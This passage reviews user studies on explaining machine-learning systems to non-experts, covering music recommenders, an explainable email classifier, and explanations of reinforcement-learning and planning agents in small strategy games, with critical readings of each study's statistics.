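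Participants then used AuPair at home over five days, for at least two hours in total. On the first and last days, they answered six questions. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and participants chose which of four actions would best achieve it. A right answer counted +1 and a wrong one −1, multiplied by a confidence value from 1 to 4 that depended on how many options the participant could rule out. Totals could range from −24, if every answer was wrong and given with full confidence, to +24.

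The group with the longer tutorial scored higher on the first day (p = 0.004) and again on the fifth (p < 0.001). This mainly shows that they remembered what they had been taught, because the extra material described how the recommender responds to every action a user could take. More surprisingly, the other group's scores did not improve significantly over five days of use, but their confidence that they understood the system rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, close to the longer-tutorial group's 5.3. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that these listeners had used the system for days and seen its responses.

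It is less clear whether the knowledge helped people correct the recommender. Only the listener can judge a playlist, so Kulesza and colleagues asked participants whether their adjustments had been worth the effort and how satisfied they were with the music. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.129), and final test scores did not predict it either (p = 0.272). But people whose scores improved more over the five days found the effort more worthwhile (p = 0.041), although improvement explained only 7 per cent of the variation. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), though the abstract presents it as significant.

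Adjusting the radio might also have improved people's understanding of it, rather than better understanding helping them adjust it well. Kulesza and colleagues argue against this. Among people who knew the internals, those whose understanding improved more had done more to adjust and check their playlists (r = 0.39), while the other group showed almost no correlation (r = 0.01). But with about 30 people in each group, the two correlations do not differ significantly (p is about 0.13). The pattern may mean that people learn more from adjusting a system once they know roughly what their adjustments do, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

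Participants who received the extra tutorial reported no greater mental workload than those who did not. The negative adjectives they chose for AuPair included "simplistic" and "annoying", while the other group chose "confusing" and "overwhelming". Twenty-two of the 30 who received the tutorial became more confident with computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 who did not. The paper tests the 22 only against an even split, and a direct comparison of the two groups falls just short of significance (p is about 0.06).

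### Soundness and completeness

A human instructor had taught AuPair's listeners, but a company with millions of users could not afford to teach them this way. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) therefore tested written explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. Soundness is how accurately each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers.

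Their new recommender worked in two stages. It searched data on 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes best matched five artists the participant had named, and took 20 more artists from those people's listening. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. A decision tree is a sequence of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, and each tree was trained on a different random sample of songs. One of the study's sheets explains the choice of "Breed" by Nirvana, for which 93 of the 100 trees voted. The table adapts that sheet to show how the two properties can vary independently.

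| Explanation of "Breed" | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen people with tastes like yours led us to Nirvana. We compared the song with music they play, using 100 decision trees, and 93 predicted that you would like it. Here are four of the trees, and a list of every feature they can use. | Yes | Nearly; 96 trees are missing |
| Here are four of the decision trees that chose this song. | Yes | No; it omits how we found the artist and how many trees agreed |
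| Fifteen people with tastes like yours led us to Nirvana. We then chose this song for its danceability, and we are 93 per cent confident. | No; the trees combine several features | Yes, in that it covers every stage |

Seventeen people listened to up to eight recommended songs with paper explanations, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. One group received explanations high in both properties, one received explanations with medium levels of both, and two received explanations high in one property and low in the other. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

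The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. But three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest explanations, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. Only people with the fullest explanations correctly described how the software chose songs. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People in the two high-completeness groups named more features that the system used (5.5 on average against 4.3) and fewer that it did not (4.6 against 6.3). They also found the explanations more worthwhile.

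Explanations that were highly sound but incomplete produced some of the poorest mental models. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the intricate tree diagrams took up participants' attention. They report that participants with highly sound explanations looked at the overview sheet 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for those with the least sound explanations. But one of the two high-soundness groups never received an overview sheet, so if the average includes that group, it is not evidence about attention.

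Simplified explanations had a different drawback. The three lowest trust ratings came from people whose sheets attributed each song to a single feature. One of them could not understand why the explanation mentioned only loudness. Her doubt was justified, but she and others in her group also wrongly doubted that their explanations covered everything important, when the sheets were low only in soundness.

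All 17 participants had a full list of the features the software could use, but each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. They apparently based these guesses on what they themselves listen for in a song.

Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestions for later studies. Understanding scores also depended closely on what each sheet contained. Participants lost credit for describing the system as following a single decision tree, even though the medium group's explanation showed a single tree. Nobody had to predict which song would come next. People with better mental models were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the recommendations.

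### Letting users correct the explanation

*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) had already proposed that the system should explain its decisions to the user and the user should explain her corrections to the system. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) developed this idea into a set of design principles. Explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming the user. She should be able to act on the explanation itself and undo what she did. The system should always honour her feedback and show her even the small changes that result.

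Completeness conflicts with the warning against overwhelming people. More recent work suggests that presenting detail in steps can ease the conflict. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who could open a detailed explanation step by step took in more of it, with about the same mental load as people who read a summary. People who saw all the detail at once did not reliably give better critiques than the summary readers.

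The 2015 prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It used a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each folder *c* by multiplying probabilities:

P(*c*) × P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*) × …

P(*c*) is the folder's share of the messages already filed. Each other factor is the probability of one word in the message, given that folder. The classifier estimates this as (*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*), where *F* is the number of times the word has occurred in the folder and *p* is a small number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses.

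Suppose it uses ten words, which together have occurred 30 times in each folder. "Stanley" accounts for four of the 30 occurrences in hockey and none in baseball, so its probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 30) = 0.125 for hockey and 1/40 = 0.025 for baseball. If the folders are the same size, a message whose only listed word is "stanley" goes to hockey with 83 per cent confidence. If baseball holds three times as many messages, the confidence drops to 62.5 per cent.

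Users saw both parts of this calculation. For each message, a word cloud showed the words that counted towards the prediction, with larger words favouring one folder more strongly, and a bar chart showed the folder sizes. Another panel listed every word in use, with a bar for its importance to each topic. Users could add or remove words or drag the bars, and dragging a bar up raised *p*. Raising it from 1 to 11 for "stanley" in hockey would make the probability 15/50 = 0.3 and, with folders of equal size, increase the confidence to 92 per cent. Arrows marked every figure that had gone up or down, and a grey background marked messages whose predicted folder had just changed.

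Each correction is therefore also a small experiment. The user expects a word to have a certain effect, changes its weight, and sees which messages move. If none move, she learns that the word matters less than she thought.

To test the design, the researchers gave 40 people the full prototype and 37 a version without explanations that only let them file messages. The classifier started with five examples of each sport and 1,185 unsorted messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Afterwards they saw three short training messages about swimming and tennis, and had to predict where a classifier trained on them would put 12 new messages and explain why. The researchers scored only the reasons, because a participant could guess the folder correctly.

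People who had used the explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 on average, against 10.4 for the others. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, on which they scored 6.8 out of 8 against 2.8. However, the researchers gave the explanation group a list of important words to use during the test, and gave the other group none. The result shows that people could read and apply such an explanation, but not how much of it they would have remembered without the list.

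The explanation group's classifiers were also more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77 for the other group, even though the explanation group had filed only 47 messages on average against 182. F1 combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier found, and equals 1 when both are perfect. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results with a classifier that used every word in the filed messages, the ranking reversed, with plain filing at 0.94 and explanatory debugging at 0.87. Explanations therefore helped most when examples were scarce, and a user with plenty of messages and the patience to file them could do better that way.

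Participants who understood the system better tended to build better classifiers (ρ = 0.28, p = 0.013), but this correlation pools both groups. The group with explanations scored higher on both measures, which could produce a correlation even if understanding contributed nothing to accuracy. Because that group received explanations and new controls together, the experiment also cannot show how much people learned from making corrections. Making corrections may have helped, since participants learned the role of words, which they could adjust directly, far better than the role of folder size, which they could see in a chart but had no slider for. Even the explanation group scored only 1.8 out of 8 on folder size.

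Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that the user can change the model in this design, but the explanation is not interactive. She cannot change it to answer her own question. Users might also learn different things depending on which mistakes they see first. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports an experiment with an image model in which the order of correct and incorrect explanations within a session had at best a limited effect on the quality of people's feedback. A run of early failures may have made participants rely less on the model for difficult images, but they rated its accuracy and their trust in it no differently.

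### What limits the lesson

Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes partly because they could explain it almost exactly. EluciDebug began with ten words, and its designers set 50 as the most a user should have to deal with. They acknowledge that simplifying a more complex model makes the explanation less sound or less complete, so the full explanation that worked best for music listeners may not be possible for an aircraft's learned policy. The policy's designers would also need features with names, because people know what "stanley" or a fast tempo is, but an operator couldn't make sense of a slider for an unlabelled weight in a network.

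Mistakes in these studies also did little harm and were easy to recognise. A listener knows at once that she dislikes a song, and a mail user can undo a bad correction. But the aircraft's operator may not learn that a route was poor until the mission is over, and she cannot experiment freely with a policy that might crash the aircraft.

Knowing how a system works does not always help people catch its mistakes, even when those mistakes do little harm. In the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, two of every five suggestions from the writing assistant contained a deliberate language error. Participants who had watched a video on how the assistant works answered more questions about its workings correctly and found it easier to use than participants who had learned only how to use it, but their finished letters contained more errors (d = 0.67). The researchers suggest that feeling well informed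 may have made them trust the suggestions too much. The video's content may also matter. AuPair's tutorial explained what each of the listener's controls would do, whereas knowing how a language model produces and filters its suggestions does not help a writer spot a misspelt word.

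## A strategy-game agent shown with four kinds of explanation

With DARPA funding, Burnett and other researchers at Oregon State University tried to apply the principles of soundness and completeness to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent's neural networks are much harder to explain than Kulesza and colleagues' mail sorter. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) compared four groups of people who watched the same agent play the same game. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both.

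### The Four Towers game

Commercial strategy games offer too many choices for a controlled experiment. StarCraft II allows about 10²⁶ actions at a typical moment, and people watching such games can miss the decisions that researchers want to ask about. The Oregon State group therefore built a small game, later called Four Towers. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. The quadrants contain enemy tanks or forts, towns and cities that may be hostile or friendly, and at every decision the agent must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for doing the same to friends. After each kill it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left, and the game ends when the tank dies. A big fort can be worth more points than a small one, but it also does more damage, so the tank may not survive to earn more.

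The 124 participants came from Oregon State. None was studying computer science or had taken a course in AI, although 97 had played strategy games for ten hours or more. The researchers randomly assigned each session of one to six people to a condition, which produced groups of 30 to 32. After a 20-minute tutorial, participants worked through 14 decisions. For each one, they saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They then saw the attack and any explanation their group received. An explanation could therefore improve only later predictions, and only if it taught the participant something that applied to them. At the end, participants wrote a rulebook describing the agent's method.

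The conditions also differed in the questions people answered. After each decision, people who saw maps or bars had to say which map or bar was most important and why, but the group without explanations did not. Answering this question may itself have taught people something and produced part of any advantage they had.

### How a saliency map is made and read

To find out which objects a saliency map should highlight, Anderson and colleagues changed one object in the game at a time and ran the network again. They raised and lowered an object's health by 30 per cent, removed a tank, or turned an enemy into a friend, a big object into a small one, or a city into a fort. If *s* is the real situation and *s*′ the altered one, the saliency of the altered object is

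|*Q*(*s*′, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)|

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is, as before, the estimated future reward from action *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate for attacking a fort is 60 points. It rises to 85 if the fort has less health and falls to 50 if it has more. The changes are 25 and 10, and the map uses the larger. The researchers divided each result by the largest they had found in 16,855 games and coloured the object accordingly, from black for no effect through red, orange and yellow to white.

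Participants saw separate maps for health, size, tanks, friend or enemy, and city or fort. A white fort on the health map means the estimate depends heavily on that fort's health. The map does not show whether more health would raise or lower the estimate, because the formula discards the sign. It also does not show whether the agent would have chosen differently if the fort had been weaker. The tutorial compared the maps to "where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to remember, but it suggests a gaze, when the colours measure sensitivity.

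### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition, which Martin Erwig and colleagues proposed in 2018, breaks an action's *Q* value down into parts that a user can recognise. The designers divide the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each. An action's value is the sum of the values expected from each type of reward:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

The sum runs over the reward types *c*. Four Towers had six of them, and the interface drew one bar for each type under each possible action. In the invented example below, two actions have close totals for different reasons.

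| Type of reward | Attack the big fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | +30 | +45 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | +60 | +95 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −12 | −25 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −18 | −37 |
| Towns and cities damaged | −8 | −15 |
| Towns and cities destroyed | −12 | −25 |
| **Total** | **40** | **38** |

The agent attacks the big fort because that attack has a total of 40 points, while attacking the small fort has 38. The totals are close, but the bars show that attacking the small fort would gain 50 more points from enemies and lose 52 more for harm to friends. A tank that attacks the small fort loses less health, so it survives to play more maps, where it can gain more points from enemies and also do more harm to friends.

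These bars are the numbers the agent uses to choose, so the explanation does not rely on a second, simpler model that imitates the first. But a user still cannot see how each network arrived at its bar, and the estimates can be wrong. In training, the agent updated each one as follows:

*Q*_c(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*_c(*s*, *a*) + α [*R*_c(*s*, *a*) + γ *Q*_c(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *R*_c is the reward of type *c* just received, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action. With α = 0.1, each update moved the old estimate a tenth of the way towards the new evidence. To explore, the agent acted at random 90 per cent of the time at the start of training and 10 per cent at the end. Some of those random actions were attacks on friends, and the penalties lowered the estimates. The trained agent no longer attacked friends unless it had no alternative, but its bars still showed heavy predicted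 losses from doing so. Anderson and colleagues call this flaw the agent's paranoia.

### What participants wrote about the agent

The researchers scored the rulebooks against four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large and healthy targets. They added 5 or 10 points for subtler insights and deducted 5 or 15 for most mistakes. Changing these additions and deductions made little difference to the comparison between groups.

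Only the combined explanation, with both reward bars and maps, produced significantly better scores than no explanation (p = 0.005). The variance figures in the paper imply a gap of about 23 points. The paper does not report a test of the combined group against the group with reward bars alone, so this result does not establish that people need both displays. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than people who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps showed an advantage that was not significant (p = 0.086).

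The bars also revealed the agent's flaw, its paranoia, to a few people. All eight participants who described it had seen bars. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when its tank was about to be destroyed, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so ten out of fifteen could easily be chance, though the researchers take it as a strength of the maps.

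Participants who saw bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007). The combined group had the most to read, with 24 bars on screen and a set of saliency maps for each. The saliency group saw only one set, for the action the agent had chosen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report of the experiment, records that people in the combined group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups together.

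### What participants predicted

How well people predicted the agent varied sharply between decisions. Almost everyone was right at decision 5, where there was only one enemy to attack. At decisions 10 and 12 the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Everyone in the group with reward bars alone got decision 10 wrong. At decisions 6, 9 and 11 the combined group did worst and the group without explanations did best. One member of the combined group complained that it was confusing to work out the main factor from all the maps and bars.

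Reward bars had their clearest advantage on three maps with enemy tanks. The agent left a tank alone unless it was the only enemy, even when the tank threatened a friendly city. Most participants expected the agent to defend the city. At decision 4, only 19 of the 124 participants predicted correctly, and about two-thirds of those 19 had seen reward bars. No bar was labelled for enemy tanks, so participants who saw the bars may have inferred that destroying a tank was worth little to the agent.

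Dodge, Anderson and colleagues write in a 2021 summary, *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, that reward bars helped prediction more than saliency maps did. The evidence for that is thin. The 2020 paper concludes that it "remains unclear" whether the bars helped people predict, and the saliency group had the highest accuracy at five decisions, the same total as the two groups with bars. The bars' advantage on the tank maps is more specific and more believable, because participants cited the trade-off that the bars displayed in their written reasons.

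The study also found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions. Differences in difficulty could have hidden some learning, because everyone faced two hard decisions, 10 and 12, late in the session. A better test would repeat decisions of known difficulty or vary their order between participants. The researchers later built an agent whose planning they could display as a tree, along with a procedure for reviewing decisions, which the next section covers.

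### Why a good rulebook can go with poor predictions

General principles about the agent can be true but too broad to predict a particular choice. A participant who wrote that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score and attacks enemies would earn 75 points. But she could not predict from those statements which of the three big enemy forts the agent would attack at decision 10.

A prediction can also be right for a reason that the rubric marks as wrong. At decision 6, a participant who saw no explanations correctly predicted the agent's choice, reasoning that the object had the least health of all the enemies. The agent generally preferred healthy targets, and the rubric deducted five points for the belief that it preferred weak ones.

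The rubric may also have favoured people who saw reward bars. Answers earned 25 points for saying that the agent maximises its score, and any description of the agent assigning scores and deciding by them counted, which is what the bars show. Of the 46 people who earned this credit, 36 had seen bars, so this item alone gave people with bars an average lead of about ten points. Those who earned the credit had learned something true about how the agent works, but it applies equally to every decision and so does not help predict any particular one.

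Reward bars also changed how people made predictions. Participants in the two groups with bars often tried to imagine the next set of bars, on average at more than three of the 14 decisions, compared with one in the saliency group. People who had only bars also cited the current map less often than any other group did. Imagining the bars is sensible if users can estimate them, but they have to do so for a map they have never seen, from a handful of earlier examples, and may overlook something on the map that would have shown them the answer. At decision 10, for example, one participant with bars compared the health of the forts but did not consider the health of the agent's own tank, which the researchers think may have been decisive.

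### Giving credit for near misses

All of these prediction results count answers as right or wrong, so a near miss scores the same as a blunder. An explanation that turned blunders into near misses would appear to have no effect. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) add in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* that the problem grows with the number of possible actions, because exactly correct predictions become rare.

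Their reply is to grade each answer by the agent's own estimates. Loss in Value is defined as

LV(*â*, *a*ᵢ) = *V*(*â*) − *V*(*a*ᵢ)

where *â* is the action the agent took, *a*ᵢ is the action participant *i* predicted, and *V* is the value the agent estimated for each. A correct prediction scores zero, and so does a wrong one that the agent rated exactly as highly. At the first decision in Four Towers the agent's estimates for the four quadrants were 31, −28, −284 and −313.

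| Participant's prediction | Agent's estimate | Right-or-wrong score | Loss in Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual choice | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Its second choice | −28 | 0 | 59 |
| Its third choice | −284 | 0 | 315 |
| Its last choice | −313 | 0 | 344 |

This map had two enemies and two friends, so the two very low values are presumably for attacks on friends. Choosing the wrong enemy loses 59 points, and expecting the agent to attack a friend loses more than 300.

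Koujalgi and colleagues rescored the Four Towers predictions in this way and still found no significant difference between the four groups (p = 0.87). Scoring by rank, with a fixed penalty of 1 for the second choice and 2 for the third, also showed no significant difference (p = 0.59). Right-or-wrong scoring had therefore not hidden a large overall benefit from the explanations. A smaller benefit could have gone undetected, because a single prediction of an attack on a friend can outweigh several near misses and make the totals very noisy.

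The choice of measure mattered more in a new experiment, in which 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares. At the second of four predictions, only three people named the right square, but 53 named another that the agent had ranked among its best four. The eight explanation conditions did not differ significantly when predictions were scored as right or wrong, and the only significant difference when they were scored by rank was that people who saw a particular pair of displays made worse first predictions than the others (p = 0.04). That result could be chance, since there were four predictions and several measures to test, and Koujalgi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their techniques were good enough.

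Loss in Value doesn't show whether a participant understands the agent's reasons. In the invented fort example, a participant who predicted an attack on the small fort would lose only two points, even if she didn't know that the agent predicted such different consequences for the two attacks. A low loss means that the agent valued her answer nearly as highly as its own, so researchers still have to ask for her reasons. They also need an agent that assigns values to the actions it rejected, which a policy that outputs only its chosen action cannot do.

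### Whom an explanation served, and when

*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to individual predictions instead of group totals. Its 69 participants, none with a background in AI, each made 17 predictions over three games of a similar noughts-and-crosses type. Thirty-four saw the original explanations, and 35 saw a version that the designers revised to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. Each square's score was the agent's predicted chance of winning minus its predicted chance of losing. The error was the absolute difference between the score of the square the agent took and the score of the square the participant predicted.

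Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the two versions only at the last prediction, while Loss in Value showed visible differences at six. Participants' comments pointed to a new display in the revised version, which listed the five moves the agent had rated highest at its previous turn. At three of the six predictions, the game had changed little since then, and one of the listed moves was usually a good answer. At the other three, the latest move had made the list obsolete, but people who had seen it kept choosing from it. More than a third of the people with the revised version had specifically called the list useful, so designers relying on a satisfaction survey would probably have left it unchanged. Greying out the list after the opponent's next move might preserve its benefit and warn users that it was out of date.

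Hamid and colleagues also divided participants by problem-solving style, comparing people who had at least three of five traits with everyone else. The traits included avoiding risk with technology, being less confident in their abilities than their peers, and gathering information comprehensively before acting. The revised version made both groups worse at one prediction, helped both at another, and helped only the more cautious group at a third, where it made no difference to the rest. These comparisons rest on visible differences in small subgroups, and the researchers chose these predictions because the two versions already differed there. The results are therefore better treated as ideas to test in new experiments than as findings about types of people.

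Women's predictions had significantly smaller errors than men's with both versions, so the revision cannot have caused the difference. Right-or-wrong scoring did not show this difference either. The study had no group without explanations, so it is unclear whether the displays suited women better or the women were already better at predicting this agent.

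## Reviewing an agent's decisions step by step

Participants in the Four Towers study had to work out for themselves how to use the maps and bars. No combination of explanations was clearly best, and the Oregon State group first suspected that the problem was the agent, which had no model of the game that a person could learn. So they built an agent that plans ahead and showed people its plans. Looking back on the project in 2021, Dodge and colleagues reported that watching people use these plans convinced the group that users needed a procedure for studying an explanation as well as the explanation itself. People were spending effort inventing their own procedures, so the researchers designed one for them.

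### The Tug-of-War game and its planning agent

In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) describe Tug-of-War, a new game they built with StarCraft II's map editor. Two AI players compete along a top lane and a bottom lane, and each has a base, called a nexus, at its end of each lane. Every round, each player receives 100 minerals, the game's money, and can spend them on buildings in one of the lanes. Each building produces one soldier per round. A building for marines costs 50 minerals, one for banelings (which explode on contact) 75, and one for immortals 200. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. The soldiers march and fight without further orders. A player wins by destroying either enemy nexus. If all four survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest nexus loses.

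The agent uses three neural networks. An action ranker estimates how good each possible purchase is and discards the poor ones. A model of the game predicts the situation one round later from the current situation and both players' purchases. A value function estimates how the game will end from a given situation. In the version that Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) used in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, the ranker keeps 20 purchases for the agent and 10 replies for the enemy, which makes 200 combinations. The agent predicts the result of each, searches one more round ahead with fewer actions, and applies the value function to the situations it reaches.

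It then chooses by the minimax rule, which assumes that the enemy will make the most damaging reply. For one round of look-ahead, the agent picks the purchase *a* that achieves

max_a min_b *V*(*T*(*s*, *a*, *b*))

where *s* is the current situation, *b* the enemy's purchase, *T* the learned model and *V* the estimated chance of winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buying marines gives an 80 per cent chance of winning against one enemy reply and 40 per cent against another, while buying banelings gives 60 and 55. The agent buys banelings, because 55 is better than 40. All these calculations form a tree that branches from the current situation into possible futures.

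Users watched a replay of a game, stopped at a decision and opened a diagram of the tree. It showed small pictures of the predicted situations, the purchases that led to them, and bars for the chance of each outcome. The bars extend the reward decomposition of Four Towers. A game can end in eight ways, because any of the four nexuses may be destroyed or may be the weakest after 40 rounds. The chance of winning is the sum of the chances of the four endings in which an enemy nexus is destroyed or is the weakest. The whole tree was too big to display, so one version showed the agent's five best purchases. A participant in an early session asked to see the worst option too, and the version in the 2022 study showed the best two, the middle one and the worst two.

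Dodge and colleagues call the full tree a sound and complete explanation of the agent's decision. It contains every step of the search, but it does not explain how the networks produced the numbers at the ends of the branches, and one participant asked where the percentages came from. The tree's practical advantage is that much of it predicts things users can see. If it predicts four marines in the bottom lane next round and two appear, the user knows the learned model was wrong.

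### With and without look-ahead

To see whether look-ahead helped, Dodge and colleagues recruited 22 students who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. Eleven saw the whole tree, and the other 11 saw only its top, which showed the agent's possible purchases and a value for each. An agent without a model of the game could show only that much. Both groups watched the same agent play the same game, so any difference came from the display. The students studied seven decisions and had two minutes to look at each explanation.

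The researchers counted written statements that drew on the explanation and concerned the agent's reasoning. The group with look-ahead made 48, compared with 20 in the group without it. Ten of the 11 people with look-ahead made at least one, compared with five of the 11 without. In their complaints, people without look-ahead questioned the agent's strategy, asking for instance why it had left minerals unspent, while some with look-ahead identified predictions that had turned out false.

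The counts are weak evidence that people understood more. A bigger diagram gives people more to write about, and a statement did not have to be correct to count. One of the three types of statement included remarks that the explanation was confusing. The comparison of ten people with five falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.06, Fisher's exact test). Dodge and colleagues write that the study is too small for meaningful statistical comparison and shows "little to nothing" about how accurate or useful the participants' mental models were.

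Even a study this small can show that some people with no training in AI are able to read a search tree and catch mistakes they could not have found in the shorter display. Small studies also reveal design problems. Of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived, ten only panned and zoomed the diagram, so they saw only what the designers had chosen to show at the start. In an earlier study with 11 people and paper diagrams, several became certain of the agent's long-term plan, although the agent searched only two rounds ahead.

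### The seven steps

The procedure is adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader asks the soldiers what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to do better. Hospitals and fire services later adopted it, and Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis of 61 studies found a moderate benefit. In those studies, people reviewed human performance, often their own, and could say what they had been thinking. When people review a machine's decisions, the explanation display has to show how the machine reached them.

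Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) introduced the AI version in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*. It involves an assessor, who decides when to rely on the agent, and a facilitator, who runs the session. The decision in the table is invented but based on a real remark. A participant noticed that the agent had bought a baneling building because it predicted marines, and that the enemy had also sent banelings.

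| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. The facilitator defines the rules. | Banelings are effective against marines, and immortals against banelings. |
| 2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective. | It has to destroy one enemy nexus, or avoid owning the weakest nexus after 40 rounds. |
| 3. The assessor says what should happen next. | The agent should buy marines for the bottom lane. |
| 4. She watches and says what happened. | It bought a baneling building there. The enemy's marines arrived with banelings and damaged the nexus. |
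| 5. She says why it happened, then studies the explanation. | She guesses that the agent prefers stronger troops. The tree shows that it predicted an attack by marines alone. |
| 6. She draws a lesson from the decision. | She would have saved up for immortals, and will check the agent's predictions of enemy purchases from now on. |
| 7. After the last decision, she draws lessons from all of them. | The mistake recurred whenever the enemy mixed its troops, so she would not rely on the agent against such an enemy. |

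Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision. The question in step 3 about what "should" happen is ambiguous because the assessor may answer with what she would do or what she expects the agent to do. Only the second answer tests her understanding of the agent. The 2022 study removed the ambiguity by asking what the agent would do.

Of the 11 people in the paper study, only one said the procedure had not helped. Several said it kept their thinking organised, and some found the questions repetitive. Dodge and colleagues also report that different questions led people to consider different aspects of the agent. When they sorted the answers by Lim and Dey's question types, 71 of the 122 remarks about what should happen next fell under "what could happen", and 56 of the 114 about improvements fell under "how to". They acknowledge, however, that their questions were worded much like the names of these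 types, so participants may simply have been answering what was asked.

### Searching for known flaws

Every participant in these early studies used the procedure, so the studies could not show whether it made a difference. Meanwhile, *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that a small group of AI experts and developers could spot significant flaws in the agent's search trees. Khanna and colleagues combined the two lines of work by testing whether people without AI training could find such flaws, and whether the review procedure helped them.

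The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had never taken a course in AI. A coin toss assigned 33 to the review procedure and 32 to a comparison group. Everyone took part by video call and had a 30- to 40-minute tutorial. They were told that the agent would lose the game and that their task was to find problems in its actions. Both groups used identical trees to study two decisions, spending 10 to 40 minutes on each.

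The trees contained ten flaws, five for each decision. Half came from the learned model and half from the value function. In one, a damaged nexus regained its health, which the rules do not allow. In another, the agent predicted 21 marines in a lane with only four buildings to produce them. All ten began as real agent errors, but pilot participants could hardly find some of them, so the researchers exaggerated nine. For example, they set the damaged nexus's health to 20 in one predicted situation and 100 in the next.

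Khanna and colleagues measured success with recall and precision. Recall is the share of the existing flaws that a person finds, and precision is the share of her reports that identify a flaw. Because a report could be partly right, each flaw was worth two points, one for marking its location and one for describing it. With ten flaws,

recall = points / (2 × 10)

precision = points / (2 × number of reports)

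Suppose a participant submits 12 reports. She correctly locates and describes two flaws, and locates a third but misdescribes it, for a total of five points. Her recall is 5/20, or 25 per cent, and her precision is 5/24, or about 21 per cent. If she reports the same flaw again, she gains no points and her precision falls. A participant who marked everything on the screen as a problem could achieve high recall but would have poor precision.

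| Average per person | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were significant, and the one in recall was large (d = 1.12). Average recall was about three times as high in the review group as in the comparison group, and more people in the review group found each of the ten flaws. The paper's figure for how much more likely they were to find any particular flaw, almost six times, is an odds ratio, which overstates a difference in likelihood unless the event is rare.

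Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the flaws. Khanna and colleagues attribute this partly to the two-hour sessions. People would probably have done worse on the agent's errors as they naturally occurred. The researchers appear to have exaggerated every flaw except the one that nobody in the comparison group found.

### What produced the improvement

The review group answered more questions, which may have led people to write more without noticing more. The interface may have added to this effect by requiring them to finish each row of the tree before moving to another. With five rows at each of two decisions, someone who wrote something about every row would submit about ten reports. The fewest anyone in the review group submitted was nine, and three-quarters of the comparison group submitted fewer than that.

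However, precision rose, when it should have fallen if the additional reports had been guesses. This is the best evidence that the procedure made people search better, but it is fragile. The p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold, and precision did not differ significantly when the researchers analysed the learned model's errors (p = 0.12) and the value function's errors (p = 0.24) separately. The scoring may also have favoured the review group, who wrote down what the problem was, why it had occurred and what they would change, while the others wrote a single description. Longer answers give a scorer more chances to find a correct description of the flaw. Comparing only the points for location would avoid this problem.

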